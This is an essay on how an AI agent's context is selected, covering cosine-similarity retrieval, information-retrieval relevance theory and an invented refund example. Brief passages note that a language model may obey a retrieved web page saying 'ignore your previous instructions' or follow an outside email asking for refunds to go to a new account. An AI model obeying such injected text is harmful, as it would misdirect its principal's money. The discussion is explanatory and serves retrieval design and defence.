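# Topical similarity and other standards of relevance for the context an AI agent acts on

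## How an agent's context is chosen before it acts

An AI agent is a system that takes actions on someone's behalf, such as sending a message, changing a file or paying out money. Its principal is the person or organisation on whose authority it acts. Most current agents are built around a large language model, a program that takes in text and produces text. The model's context is everything it is given as input when it chooses its next action, which might include the principal's request, a company policy and last week's emails. The only other information the model can use is general knowledge from its training.

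Most systems select an agent's context by topical similarity, a computed score of how closely the words or meaning of a stored item match the request. Information scientists, thinking mostly of human searchers, have argued since the 1950s over whether a match of topic is what makes information relevant. Some have proposed that relevance depends instead on what the reader already knows, on the decision at hand, or on someone's goals.

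### How an agent works through a task

Anthropic's engineering guide *Effective context engineering for AI agents* defines agents as language models "autonomously using tools in a loop". A tool is any function the model can call, such as a database search or a payment. *A Language for Describing Agentic LLM Contexts* (Peleg Pelc, Kaminka and Goldberg, 2026) describes a common version of this loop called ReAct, short for reasoning and acting. The program around the model presents a set of possible actions, the model reasons about them and picks one, and the program carries it out and adds the result to the context for the next round. The loop ends when the model picks the action that means the task is done. To handle a refund, an agent might look up the order, search for the refund policy, call the payment tool and then write to the customer, with a separate call to the model for each step.

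The model keeps nothing from one call to the next, so the program has to rebuild the context every time. According to Peleg Pelc and colleagues, the context often includes a history of earlier steps and their outcomes, and may also include general instructions, the state of the environment, material from long-term memory, the available tools, and the agent's current goals and plans. Even a small choice, such as whether to keep the model's earlier reasoning in the history, measurably affects performance.

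A record is any single item that the program could put in front of the model. Hua, Ye and colleagues (2025), in *Context Engineering 2.0*, list the agent's working notes, memory, tool definitions and documents fetched from outside as sources of records. Tool results and messages from other people are also sources. This section uses "memory" as Ai (2026) does in *Agentic Memory Management Is the Next Frontier of Information Retrieval*, to mean information kept outside the current call that the system can add to or change, and can later use to steer the agent. A stored record has no effect until it is in the context, and admission is the decision to place it there before the agent acts.

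### Why not admit everything?

Context windows, the limits on how much text a model can take in at once, have grown large. They are measured in tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Anthropic's *How large is the context window on paid Claude plans?* lists one million tokens for several current models and equates 200,000 tokens with about 500 pages, so a million tokens is roughly 2,500 pages. OpenAI's documentation page *GPT-6 Astra* gives that model a window of 1,050,000 tokens, of which at most 922,000 can be input. Windows of this size have plenty of room for one customer's file but are far too small for everything a mid-sized company has stored.

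Cost is a second limit, and it applies well before the window is full, because the program sends a context at every step. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* lists the model's price as $8 per million input tokens. A system that sent a million tokens at each of twenty steps would pay $160 for one task. Caching lets the model reuse text it has already processed and cuts the price of that text to $0.20 per million tokens, but it saves less when the context changes from step to step.

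According to Anthropic, models also recall information from their context less accurately as the number of tokens grows, a problem it calls "context rot". This is partly because these models are transformers, in which every token can attend to every other. That makes n² pairs for n tokens, so doubling the text quadruples the number of relations the model has to track. The decline is gradual, and newer models may well be less affected, since Anthropic's guide dates from around the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic recommends finding the smallest set of "high-signal" tokens that makes the desired outcome likely. This is sensible, but it doesn't explain how a system can recognise signal before the agent has done anything.

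### From text to a ranked list

A retriever usually chooses an agent's context by scoring stored records against a request and returning those with the highest scores. A reader, here the agent's language model, then acts on those records.

The retriever's work starts before any request arrives. The system divides its documents and conversations into pieces, and an embedding model converts each piece into a vector, which is a list of numbers. Training has shaped the embedding model so that texts with similar meanings get vectors pointing in similar directions. In the experiments of *Causal Memory Policy* (2026), for example, each record is one turn of a conversation and each vector has 384 numbers. When a request comes in, the same embedding model converts it into a vector of the same length, and the retriever compares this with the stored ones. The standard measure is cosine similarity. For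 a request vector q and a record vector m,

$$\text{sim}(q, m) = \frac{q \cdot m}{\|q\| \, \|m\|}$$

The top of the fraction multiplies the two vectors number by number and adds up the products. The bottom multiplies their lengths. The result is the cosine of the angle between the vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

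Two dimensions are enough to illustrate cosine similarity. The request in this example is (4, 3), which has length 5. A record at (3, 4) also has length 5, and its score is (4×3 + 3×4) / (5×5) = 24/25 = 0.96. A record at (−3, 4) scores (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0. A record at (8, 6) is twice as long as the request but scores exactly 1, because it points the same way and the score depends only on direction. In a real embedding, the individual numbers have no readable labels such as "refunds" or "fraud", and any meaning is spread across all of them.

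Next comes the cut. The retriever sorts the records by score and admits the top k, where k is a number the designer has picked. Ji, Li and Hooi (2026), in *Memory is Reconstructed, Not Retrieved*, write the whole policy in one line:

$$\pi_{\text{sim}}(x) = \text{TopK}(\{\text{sim}(x, v)\}_{v \in \mathcal{V}},\ k)$$

Here x is the request and 𝒱 is the set of stored records. Nothing else enters the formula, so a record's date, its source, and the action the agent is about to take affect the result only if the text of the request or the record reflects them. Many systems add a minimum score. The method in *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (2026) discards every record below a threshold, then inserts the top k of the rest into the agent's prompt as guidelines. *Causal Memory Policy* sets its threshold at 0.3, so a record with a lower score is left out even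 if there is room for it.

Older methods match words. The best known, BM25, scores a record by the words it shares with the request. Rare words add more to the score, each repetition of a word adds less, and the score is adjusted for the record's length. Word matching is good at finding exact strings such as order numbers, which embeddings tend to represent imprecisely, and some systems combine the two methods. *RecMem* (2026) contrasts Mem0, a memory system that ranks by cosine similarity alone, with MemoryOS, which also uses keyword overlap.

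The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) describes ranking by cosine similarity as the most widely adopted baseline for agent memory. Of the 17 memory systems it tabulates, eight retrieve by similarity, and at least four of the others combine similarity with other criteria. Generative Agents, a simulation of characters with memories, also weighs how recent and how important a memory is. MemRL filters by similarity, then re-ranks the results by a learned estimate of how much each memory contributes to success at the task. Similarity alone is appealing because, as *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* points out, it is fast and needs no call to a language model during retrieval, whereas having a language model pick the records adds a call per task.

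Some designs let the agent run the search itself. In Letta, which *Are We Ready For An Agent-Native Memory System?* (2026) gives as an example, the model looks at its current context and issues its own search commands. Anthropic describes a similar "just in time" approach in its coding agent Claude Code, where the model starts from file paths and links and loads the contents as it needs them. In Ji and colleagues' design, the agent also uses each finding to choose where to look next. These designs make the result depend less on the wording of the original request, but the model still has to think of searching for the right thing, and its search may itself rank by embeddings, as Hua and colleagues report of Letta.

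### A refund request

In an invented example, an online shop's support agent receives the request "Refund order 4417". The shop's data store contains six records that might be relevant, each with an invented similarity score.

| Record | Content | Score | Top three? |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A general article on refunds | 0.86 | Yes |
| B | A replaced policy allowing refunds to any card | 0.84 | Yes |
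| C | Another customer's refund note | 0.81 | Yes |
| D | The current policy, allowing refunds only to the original card | 0.79 | No |
| E | An outside email asking for refunds to go to a new account | 0.77 | No |
| F | A note reporting the theft of the card ending 0932, which paid for this order | 0.22 | No |

With k = 3, the agent sees A, B and C. These include a policy that permits refunds to any card, but nothing that shows the shop has since replaced that policy. D falls 0.02 short of being included. F scores much lower because a report about a stolen card has little in common with a request for a refund, even though the two are linked through the payment for the order.

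Raising k to 4 would give the agent the current policy, but raising it far enough to include the theft report would also include the email asking it to send money to a new account. The email enters at k = 5 and the theft report at k = 6. A threshold of 0.3 would exclude the theft report at any k. With only six records, the agent could take them all, but in a store of fifty thousand, hundreds of articles, policies and notes about refunds could rank between E and F. The scores here are made up to show how standards of relevance can differ, and they are not evidence of how often real scores mislead.

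### When the reader acts

A human clerk who typed the same request into a search box and got the same three results might notice the date on the old policy, remember that the rules changed in the spring, or scroll down. Ai points out that search engines can rank and suggest results, but people decide what to do with them. In an agent, the retrieved records are part of the input from which the model produces its next action.

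Models also read differently from people. *Redefining Retrieval Evaluation in the Era of LLMs* (2025) observes that a person reads down a ranked list and stops when satisfied, while a language model takes in all the admitted documents together. *The 99% Success Paradox* (2026) notes that the model "does not skim", so every item it cannot ignore dilutes its attention and adds cost and delay. The model may also treat a record as an order. Ai gives the example of a web page containing the words "ignore your previous instructions", which a human reader would disregard but an application built on a language model may obey. Similarly, an agent could take email E as the next step of its task, where a clerk would see a suspicious message.

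People are also less likely to catch the mistake. In web search, the user judges the results directly. When a model reads the results first, as *Beyond Relevance* (2026) describes, the user judges only the finished answer. An agent may complete an action, such as issuing a refund, without giving the user an answer to judge.

There are safeguards besides choosing what enters an agent's context. The agent can read a hundred results or try dozens of different searches, and a careful developer would build the payment tool to refuse any card other than the original. But such checks only cover dangers that somebody foresaw, and for the others the agent depends on what is in its context.

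### Relevant to what?

The information scientist Saracevic (2007) reviews some thirty years of work on relevance and treats it as a relation. Information is relevant to something, in some respect and to some degree, and the kinds of relevance differ in what the information is relevant to. He also distinguishes a system's inference about relevance from the relation being inferred. A cosine score is such an inference. Because it estimates topical relevance and can be wrong, topical similarity and topical relevance need separate names.

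| Standard | What the record must fit | Question for the refund |
|---|---|---|
| Topical relevance | The subject of the request | Is it about refunds, or about this order? |
| Cognitive relevance | What the reader knows and can understand | Does it tell the model anything new? |
| Situational relevance | The task or decision at hand | Could it change whether, or where, the money goes? |
| Motivational relevance | Someone's goals and intentions | Whose aims does it serve? |
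| Admissibility | The principal, purpose and time of use | May the agent use it at all? |

The table includes admissibility, although it is not a kind of relevance. Another customer's note could be highly relevant to a refund even if the agent is not allowed to use it.

Saracevic asks how people behave with respect to relevance, which he calls a human condition. This is a descriptive question that studies of searchers can answer. What an agent should see before it moves someone's money is a normative question, and answering it from those studies also requires a premise about what the agent is for. One could assume that the agent should consult whatever its principal would have wanted it to consult, or that it should see whatever is most likely to prevent a costly error. Both premises would often lead to the same records, but a principal in a hurry might not want to hear about a stolen card,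 even if that information could prevent a costly error.

Ai proposes building "utilization models" that predict whether a given record, in a given position and format, will change what an agent does. These predictions would be useful, but they wouldn't be enough to decide which records the agent should see. Email E might change the agent's behaviour more than any other record in the store, and the shop would still want it kept away from the payment tool. Ai also remarks that search systems adapted to people's habits because nobody could redesign the people. An agent's designer can change both the retriever and the reader, and so has to decide what both should be optimized for.

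## The case for topical relevance

Topical relevance, a match of subject between record and request, is the simplest thing to optimize a retriever for. Researchers in information retrieval have judged their systems by it for most of the field's history. Its defenders can argue that subject is the part of relevance a machine can find and an outsider can check, and that the other parts depend on it, while accepting that people care about those parts too.

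### How topic became the measure

Librarians had long classified books by what they were about. Calvin Mooers, who coined the term "information retrieval", said that a system also had to specify the search. Early users soon noticed that they didn't want much of the output. According to Saracevic, the first discussions of relevance, in the early 1950s, were about these unwanted results, called "false drops". He wrote that the field chose relevance as its basic notion "more by assumption than deliberate selection".

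A 1955 proposal by Allen Kent and three colleagues introduced the two measures that researchers still use, recall and precision (which Kent's group called "relevance"):

$$\text{precision} = \frac{\text{relevant records retrieved}}{\text{all records retrieved}} \qquad \text{recall} = \frac{\text{relevant records retrieved}}{\text{all relevant records in the store}}$$

If a search returns ten records, six of them relevant, and the store holds twenty relevant ones, precision is 0.6 and recall is 0.3. Returning the whole store would give perfect recall but very low precision. Somebody has to decide which records are relevant before either number can be calculated.

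Brian Vickery, who worked for the chemical company ICI, distinguished two kinds of relevance in two papers published in 1959. The first is relevance to a subject. In *The Structure of Information Retrieval Systems*, Vickery explains that a search can return items filed under the chosen subject and also those under broader, narrower or neighbouring ones. The designer decides how widely to search. Vickery called the second kind "user relevance". He discusses it in *Subject Analysis for Information Retrieval*, where he considers how finely an index should distinguish between subjects. An index can separate the destruction of bacteria by dyestuffs from the destruction of dyestuffs by bacteria, but a person searching for one may find the other relevant too. Vickery made user relevance the controlling criterion.

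Vickery's distinction is milder than the opposition between systems and users that later writers made of it. The user's needs determine how broadly to search around the subject, and all his examples fall within some such range. He imagined a machine that would count the items users rejected and use the count to narrow its later searches.

To compare systems, researchers needed relevance judgments they could count. *Test Collection Based Evaluation of Information Retrieval Systems* (Sanderson, 2010) describes an early attempt in 1953, in which two groups ran 98 requests against 15,000 catalogue entries. Each group judged relevance separately, and their judgments were quite different because they had interpreted the requests differently. Cyril Cleverdon, who ran the best-known early tests at Cranfield in England, decided to centralize the judging.

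The first large Cranfield test compared four ways of indexing 18,000 papers, using 1,200 questions that were each written to retrieve one particular paper. For the second, in the 1960s, Cleverdon cut the collection to 1,400 documents and concentrated on judging their relevance. Researchers wrote down the question that each of about 200 of their recent papers addressed, and rated each paper's references for relevance to that question on a five-point scale. Students then checked every document against every question, and the researchers ruled on any additional relevant documents the students found. The scale partly measured usefulness, since its second-highest grade was for references without which the research would have been impracticable or much more work.

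The result was a test collection: a set of documents, a set of topics, and a list of which documents are relevant to which topics. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has used this design on a much larger scale since 1992 in its Text REtrieval Conference (TREC). TREC's assessors write the topics, each competing system submits a ranked list of documents, and the assessors judge a pool of the top documents from those lists. According to NIST's *Data* (2000), a document is relevant if someone writing a report on the subject would use information from it. The judgment is yes or no, and one relevant passage is enough, however short. *Test Collections*, a set of lecture slides, reproduces a topic on petroleum exploration near the Falkland Islands. Any document discussing such exploration counts as relevant, but documents about exploration on the South American mainland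 do not. The Cranfield judges were researchers with a real project, whereas TREC's assessors judge for an imaginary report, so their judgments depend almost entirely on a document's subject.

### Four reasons to stay with the topic

A retriever often has only the request to go on, and a request usually states a subject. *Relevance* (Mizzaro, 1997), a history covering about 160 papers, reports that Robert Fairthorne argued in 1963 for measuring relevance only from the words of the document and the request. He reasoned that once we consider the individual user, any text is relevant to any request from some point of view. His warning is fair, because any record in the refund example might matter to somebody, and a standard that admits every record can't help the retriever choose.

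Assessors can also judge topical relevance without knowing the asker. In the early 1970s, Foskett called relevance to a request a public notion, which a field can settle by consensus, and relevance to a person's need a private one. Public judgments can be reused, so a researcher can test a new retriever on topics that somebody else judged decades ago and compare the result with published scores. Private judgments would require the original askers to return with their original needs. In 1984, Ellis described this trade-off as a paradox, because researchers become less able to measure relevance as they get closer to "real" relevance.

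Relevance judgments can be reused even though judges disagree, because changing the judges has little effect on how systems compare. In 1968, Lesk and Salton found only 30% agreement between users' judgments and other people's. Cleverdon (1970), in *The effect of variations in relevance assessments in comparative experimental tests*, used three new sets of judgments to re-rank nineteen index languages, which are schemes for describing documents. The correlation with the original ranking never fell below 0.921, where 1 would mean an identical order. Voorhees, in *Philosophy of IR Evaluation*, reports similar stability for 48 TREC topics with three independent sets of judgments. She acknowledges that test collections assume topical similarity can stand in for relevance and that their absolute scores mean little, but argues that they reliably show which of two systems is better and that many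 techniques developed on them have improved working systems.

The judges in these experiments disagree while applying much the same standard. If all of them reject the theft report because it is about something else, their judgments can't be used to tell which system would have been better at finding it. The evidence on whether topical relevance correlates with usefulness is mixed. Of the studies Mizzaro reviews, one by Saracevic, Kantor and two colleagues found a good correlation between the topical relevance of search results and their overall usefulness to the person who asked. Regazzi found no significant difference between judgments of the two, though in an artificial setting. Su studied searches in an operational setting and found that seven of twenty measures, not including precision, correlated with how successful users thought a search had been.

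The third reason is that topical similarity takes little computation to measure. A record's subject doesn't depend on who is asking, so a system can compute the record's vector once and use it for every later request. With vectors of 384 numbers, comparing a request with a million records takes 384 million multiplications, which an ordinary computer can do in about a second. A system would have to work out a record's usefulness again for each decision.

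The fourth advantage is that other people can audit the choice of records, which matters more for agents than for search engines. If the shop's agent sends a refund to the wrong card, an investigator who has the request and the records can check whether each record was on the subject, and can rerun the retriever to get the same scores. If the retriever had chosen records by guessing what the principal wanted, the investigator would have to reconstruct the guess. Topical relevance is easier to audit than topical similarity, however. An investigator can see that both refund policies are about refunds, but can't tell from the embeddings why the replaced policy scored 0.84 and the current one 0.79.

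### Topic as the first filter

Dagobert Soergel's scheme of 1994 makes topicality a precondition for every other kind of relevance. In Mizzaro's summary, a record is topically relevant if it can in principle help to answer the user's question. It is pertinent if it is topically relevant and the user can also understand and use it. It has utility if it is pertinent and also gives the user information they didn't already have. Each set therefore sits inside the one before:

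$$\text{useful} \subseteq \text{pertinent} \subseteq \text{topically relevant}$$

If this is right, a system can filter by topic without losing anything useful, and save the harder judgments for the few records that remain. Boyce proposed such a search in 1982, with one stage to find all the topical documents and another to pick out the informative ones. The agent memory system MemRL has a similar design.

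Neither a broad nor a narrow reading of "topically relevant" gives the designer a filter that is both easy to build and guaranteed to keep everything useful. On the broad reading, the theft report passes Soergel's test because it can help answer whether to pay out on order 4417. But a filter that lets through everything that could help is as hard to build as the later stages it was supposed to make easier. If topical relevance instead means being about the same subject, the filter is easy to build, but the theft report is useful without being topical, so useful items are no longer a subset of topical ones.

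Don Swanson had a different reason for leaving the user's needs aside. He thought a search system may have no way to work with them. In his 1986 article, which Saracevic discusses, subjective relevance is "a mental experience", and a document is relevant if the requester says it is. Objective relevance is a logical relation between the request and a document. Swanson connected the two with the philosopher Karl Popper's distinction between the world of mental states and the world of recorded knowledge. A program can compare a written request with documents because both are recorded knowledge. The requester's experience is a mental state, and Swanson thought the problem of describing it for a search was "essentially intractable". Two decades later, Saracevic judged that the pessimists about this problem were still ahead in practice.

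Swanson's argument is good against standards of relevance that require reading someone's mind, but it supports topical relevance less than it might seem to. A logical relation can hold between texts on different subjects, and Swanson himself later made medical discoveries by connecting literatures that had seemed unrelated. A task or a pending decision can also be written down, just as a subject can. The shop's agent can identify its next action, sending money to a card, without reading anyone's mind.

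### The probability ranking principle

A system that follows the probability ranking principle orders records by their estimated probability of being relevant, highest first. Robertson (1977), in *The Probability Ranking Principle in IR*, showed that this order is optimal under certain assumptions.

A simple version of the argument goes as follows. Let pᵢ be the probability that record i is relevant. If the system admits a set S of k records, the expected number of relevant ones is

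$$E[\text{relevant records in } S] = \sum_{i \in S} p_i$$

If S leaves out a record with a higher probability than one it contains, swapping the two increases the sum. The best set is therefore the k records with the highest probabilities. Dividing the sum by k gives the expected precision, so this set maximizes that too. This holds for every k, so the designer doesn't need to know how far down the list the reader will go.

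Robertson's probability ranking principle gives similarity ranking some theoretical backing. A cosine score is not a probability, but sorting by it produces the same list as sorting by probability of relevance if a higher score always goes with a higher probability. The principle doesn't favour topic over other standards. Robertson states it for the probability of "relevance or usefulness", so anyone able to estimate usefulness should rank by that instead.

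Robertson recognized that the principle has a weakness, which is that it assesses each document independently of the rest. Suppose the shop has two identical copies of its current policy, each with a 0.8 probability of being relevant, and a payment record with a probability of 0.6. If there is room for two records, the principle selects both copies, for an expected total of 1.6 relevant records. But the second copy adds no information, so the expected number of records that help the agent is only 0.8. With one copy and the payment record, that number would be 1.4.

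A record's value can also depend on which other records the agent sees. A note that a card has been stolen and a record of which card paid for an order may each look unimportant, but together they are a reason to stop a refund. The shop's replaced policy could badly mislead an agent that sees it alone, but does much less harm next to the current one, so no single value for it can be right in both cases.

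Relevance also comes in degrees, which complicates ranking. One record might be almost certain to help a little, while another has an even chance of being decisive. Robertson and Belkin (1978), in *Ranking in Principle*, show that ranking by probability and ranking by degree give different orders, and conclude that no single principle can replace the two. The only general solution they could see was to determine how every possible ranking would affect the user. Six records can be ranked in 720 ways, and twenty in more than two quintillion. They thought more practical approximations were possible, and sorting by a single score can be defended as one of them.

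### When the topics don't match

Rebecca Green accepts that topicality is a major factor in relevance, but she objects to the idea that being topically relevant means having the same topic. In *Topical relevance relationships. I. Why topic matching fails* (1995), she writes that researchers had assumed this "without particular warrant". Part of her evidence comes from recall failures, where a search missed relevant texts.

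Such texts are hard to study because a researcher who collects examples by searching for a topic will mostly find examples that match it. Green and Bean (1995), in *Topical relevance relationships. II. An exploratory study and preliminary typology*, avoided this problem by starting with a random selection of headings from a topical concordance, a guide to passages on religious themes. They worked out what need a reader looking up each heading might have, then examined how the passages listed there related to that need. Some relationships were matches, some were hierarchical, as between a general subject and a particular case, and others were structural, a category that might include the link between a disease and its treatment. Huang (2009), in *Relevance, Rhetoric, and Argumentation*, a dissertation that Soergel supervised, later distinguished 227 kinds of topical relationship.

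Green's critique counts more against topical similarity than against Soergel's broad notion of topical relevance, which includes all these relationships. Embeddings capture some of them, such as the one between a disease and its treatment, because texts about a disease often mention its treatment. But a single score doesn't indicate which kind of relationship produced it, and some kinds will barely affect the score.

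Saracevic calls a direct correspondence between query and record weak relevance, and uses strong relevance for what people can derive from a record by intellect and imagination, whether or not it is on the topic. As he puts it, "Weak relevance goes with systems, strong with people." He thinks even the weakest kind is very hard to deal with, and suggests that information retrieval flourished because it settled for weak relevance, while artificial intelligence struggled because it had taken on the whole of human intelligence. In 2007 he wrote that "intelligent agent" was an oxymoron.

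A defender of topical relevance can accept Green's relationships and Saracevic's distinction but reply that a search system couldn't have used them. To see that a stolen card matters to a refund, one has to know how card refunds work and which card paid for the order. People often know such things, and experts know more. Saracevic suggests that a person with little expertise judges relevance much as an automaton does. A system that compares words has no expertise, so it should match topics well and leave the rest to the reader.

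### What language models change

This reply was strong in 2007 but is weaker now, because language models have extensive general knowledge. A current model given the refund request, the payment record and the theft report together would very probably connect them. Its training data wouldn't show which card paid for order 4417, but an agent can look that up if it identifies the need.

The remaining part of the reply is mostly about cost. If the shop's fifty thousand records average 200 tokens each, they total ten million tokens. At an assumed price of $8 per million tokens, having a model read them all for a single refund would cost $80. Caching could cut this to a few dollars if the records rarely changed, and a smaller model would be cheaper still. But reading the records one at a time could miss those that matter only in combination, and fifty thousand records form about 1.25 billion pairs.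 A shop wouldn't spend this much on a $30 refund, but a bank might well do so before releasing a large loan.

Swanson's point about intractability is also somewhat weaker when the reader is a program. A developer can run the model with and without a record and compare its actions. No one could do that with a human searcher, who can't unread a document. Robertson and Belkin's idea of trying different rankings on the user also becomes possible, at least for short lists. Topic is still a sensible first pass where a missed record would do little harm, but the claim that a machine can't do any better no longer holds.

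### A topic judge and the refund

In the style of TREC, the topic for the refund example might be "refunds", with a description asking what the shop's records contain about refunding orders. For each record, the judge decides whether a report on that subject would use anything in it. The general article (A) and the current policy (D) are easy to accept. The report would use the replaced policy (B) as history and the other customer's note (C) as a case. It would also mention the outside email (E), which asks for refunds to go to a new account. The judge would reject the theft report (F), which is about a stolen card, unless they knew which card had paid for the order. These judgments depend heavily on the topic's wording. For instance, C would drop out if the topic were restricted to this customer's refund.

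With A to E marked relevant, the retriever that returned A, B and C has a precision of 3/3, or 1, and a recall of 3/5, or 0.6. Because the judgments are yes or no, returning the current policy instead of the old one would not have changed either score. Raising k to 5 brings both measures to 1. At k = 6 the theft report is included and precision falls to 5/6, or about 0.83. The only set with a perfect score therefore includes the email asking for money to go to a new account and excludes the report of the stolen card.

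## Cognitive relevance and what the reader already knows

On the cognitive view, a record is relevant only if it changes what its reader knows and the change is worth the effort of reading. Unlike topical relevance, this can't be judged without knowing who will read the record. A train timetable is relevant to a traveller who doesn't know when the train leaves, but not to one who has memorised it. Soergel's nested scheme also had a place for new information, but only among records that were already on the topic, which the cognitive view doesn't require.

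The most developed version of cognitive relevance is relevance theory, which the anthropologist Dan Sperber and the linguist Deirdre Wilson published in 1986. They meant it to explain how listeners work out what speakers mean, not to guide the design of search engines.

### Effect and effort

According to Wilson and Sperber's *Relevance Theory* (2004), an input such as a sight, an utterance or a memory is relevant to someone when it combines with what they already assume to produce a "positive cognitive effect", meaning a worthwhile difference to their picture of the world. For example, it might settle a doubt or correct a mistake. They consider the most important kind of effect to be a contextual implication, a conclusion that follows from the input and the person's background assumptions together but from neither alone. Someone who sees a train arrive, checks a watch and remembers the timetable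 can conclude that the train is late.

Two conditions determine how relevant an input is. Other things being equal, greater positive effects make it more relevant, and greater effort of perception, memory and inference makes it less so. Wilson and Sperber illustrate both with Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken. She rings her host to ask about dinner, and the host could truthfully give any of three answers:

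1. We are serving meat.
2. We are serving chicken.
3. Either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46.

The second answer is more relevant than the first because it implies everything the first does and also bears on Mary's allergy. The third is logically equivalent to the second, since 7² − 3 is 46, but Mary has to do arithmetic to work that out. It is less relevant than the second because it takes more effort for the same effect.

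The theft report in the refund example is highly relevant by these conditions, although the topic judge rejected it. The report and the shop's current policy together imply that the refund would go to a stolen card, which neither record implies alone. The best argument for the cognitive standard is that it explains why a record on a different topic can matter.

The conditions don't determine which of two records is more relevant when one has a greater effect but also takes more effort to process. Wilson and Sperber accept this. They think that processing time and the number of implications can perhaps be measured, that the strength of an implication and the level of attention probably can't, and that people compare relevance by intuition anyway. A retriever has no such intuition, so it has to sort fifty thousand records by a numerical score.

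### Harter against topicality

*Psychological relevance and information science* (Harter, 1992) brought the theory into information science. Harter rejected topical relevance outright and replaced it with "psychological relevance", the power of a record to change a reader's cognitive state. According to Saracevic, he argued for this by taking problems that interested him and showing how articles he read were relevant to him, though they weren't directly about those problems. A retriever that matched articles to the subject of his problem would have had no basis for returning them.

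If Harter was right, relevance also changes as the reader learns. An article relevant on Monday may be irrelevant on Tuesday because the reader now knows its contents, and two articles with the same content can't both be fully relevant to someone who reads one after the other. This addresses the problem that duplicate policies pose for the probability ranking principle. But it also undermines the reusable relevance judgments that test collections depend on, and Harter discussed how hard his notion would be to test and apply.

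Howard White tried to make it computable. White (2007), in *Combining bibliometrics, information retrieval, and relevance theory, Part 1*, treats relevance as a ratio and estimates it with tf*idf, a standard formula for weighting words:

$$\text{relevance} = \frac{\text{cognitive effects}}{\text{processing effort}} \approx \text{tf} \times \text{idf}$$

The user supplies a seed term. For any other item, tf is how often it occurs with the seed, and White takes this to predict the item's effect on the user. The second factor, idf, is larger for items that are rare in the whole collection. White takes a higher idf to predict less effort for the user, assuming that rare, specific items are easier to relate to the seed than common ones.

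Saracevic thought that White had applied the theory in practice but could have built the same system without it. A more serious problem is that neither factor depends on the reader. Two people who enter the same seed term get the same weights, even if one of them already knows the literature well. BM25 relies on much the same two quantities, so White's attempt to compute cognitive relevance came close to the topical matching that Harter wanted to replace.

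### Is the theory untested?

Saracevic objected that Sperber and Wilson supported relevance theory with invented conversations, and that "proof by example is no proof". He wrote in 2007 that the experiments they had promised had not appeared and that the theory might not be testable at all. He also repeated earlier critics' complaint that the theory had no connection to human motivation and treated people as perfectly rational.

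The first complaint was partly out of date. Wilson and Sperber had already described several experiments, including one from 1995 on a reasoning puzzle. Participants see four cards showing 6, 4, E and A, and must say which to turn over to check whether every card with a 6 on one side has an E on the other. The right answer is 6 and A, but most people choose 6 alone, or 6 and E. Sperber, Cara and Girotto predicted that people would find the right answer if the combination that breaks the rule, a 6 with an A, became easier to think of and more worth thinking about. When they told participants that a machine had been misprinting cards in this way and that the engineer who had repaired it was stating the rule, a majority chose correctly.

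In a second experiment, from 2002, researchers asked strangers in public places for the time. Relevance theory predicts that someone whose watch shows 11:58 will say "twelve" to save the listener effort, unless the two minutes matter. The strangers tended to round, but they gave exact answers when there were subtle signs that the asker needed them.

These results support the theory as an account of conversation more than they support its use in retrieval, because a speaker is trying to be relevant to a particular listener, while most stored records were written for somebody else. White has applied the theory to retrieval in *Some new tests of relevance theory in information science* and in White (2017), *Relevance theory and distributions of judgments in document retrieval*. The later article uses the theory to explain how judges in more than fifty published experiments spread documents over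 scales with three or more grades, which is a weaker test than predicting new results. Wilson and Sperber also concede that their most general claim, that human cognition tends to maximise relevance, can be tested only indirectly.

Sperber and Wilson partly address motivation in the 1995 postface to the second edition of their book, where they tie positive effects to a person's "cognitive functions or goals". Their theory therefore covers goals such as knowing more and being wrong less often, but not a shopkeeper's wish to keep a customer. Hjørland objects altogether to the focus on individual psychology and defines relevance by a task and its goal.

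### A language model as the reader

Harter could not measure a reader's state of knowledge before and after an article. With a language model a researcher can come close, by comparing its responses with and without a record. Zhang, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Specific Utility for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, built their definition of usefulness on this comparison. For a passage d, a language model L and a question q,

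$$u(d; L, q) = \text{Acc}(L(q, d)) - \text{Acc}(L(q, \varnothing))$$

L(q, d) is the model's response with the passage, and L(q, ∅) is its response without any passage. Acc is 1 if the response contains an accepted answer and 0 otherwise. For a single question, u is therefore 1, 0 or −1, and the passage counts as useful to that model only if u is 1.

Suppose the question is who coined the term "information retrieval", and the passage correctly names Calvin Mooers. Four imaginary models could respond in four ways:

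| Model | Correct without the passage? | Correct with it? | u |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't know, and understands the passage | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Already knows | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Doesn't know, and misreads the passage | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Already knows, but the passage confuses it | 1 | 0 | −1 |

The passage is the same in all four rows, and a topic judge would mark it relevant in each. It scores zero in the second row because it isn't new, and in the third because the model couldn't use it. These causes correspond roughly to Sperber and Wilson's effect and effort, although they produce the same score.

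Zhang and colleagues tested four models that are small by current standards, Llama 3.1-8B and Qwen3 at 8B, 14B and 32B. They used six question-answering datasets: Natural Questions, TriviaQA, a factual subset of MS MARCO, HotpotQA, FEVER and 2WikiQA. For each question, a retriever returned twenty passages. They gave each model the passages one at a time and recorded which ones turned a wrong answer into a right one. On the first three datasets, they also tried passages that human annotators had chosen as evidence.

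For Natural Questions, which consists of real Google queries, the percentages of correct answers were:

| Evidence given to the model | Llama 3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Qwen3-14B | Qwen3-32B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.2 | 24.7 | 30.4 | 34.5 |
| All twenty retrieved passages | 58.1 | 58.4 | 60.7 | 64.1 |
| Human-chosen passages | 70.5 | 67.3 | 71.6 | 73.6 |
| The model's own useful passages, from both sources | 80.3 | 78.6 | 80.7 | 82.2 |

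Each model did best with the passages that had proved useful to it, scoring 9 to 11 percentage points higher than with human-chosen passages on this dataset and 5 to 8 points higher on TriviaQA and MS MARCO. Human-chosen passages generally worked better than those that had proved useful to a different model. Qwen3-8B, for example, scored 67.3% with the human-chosen passages but only 55.0% with the passages, out of the twenty retrieved, that were useful to Llama.

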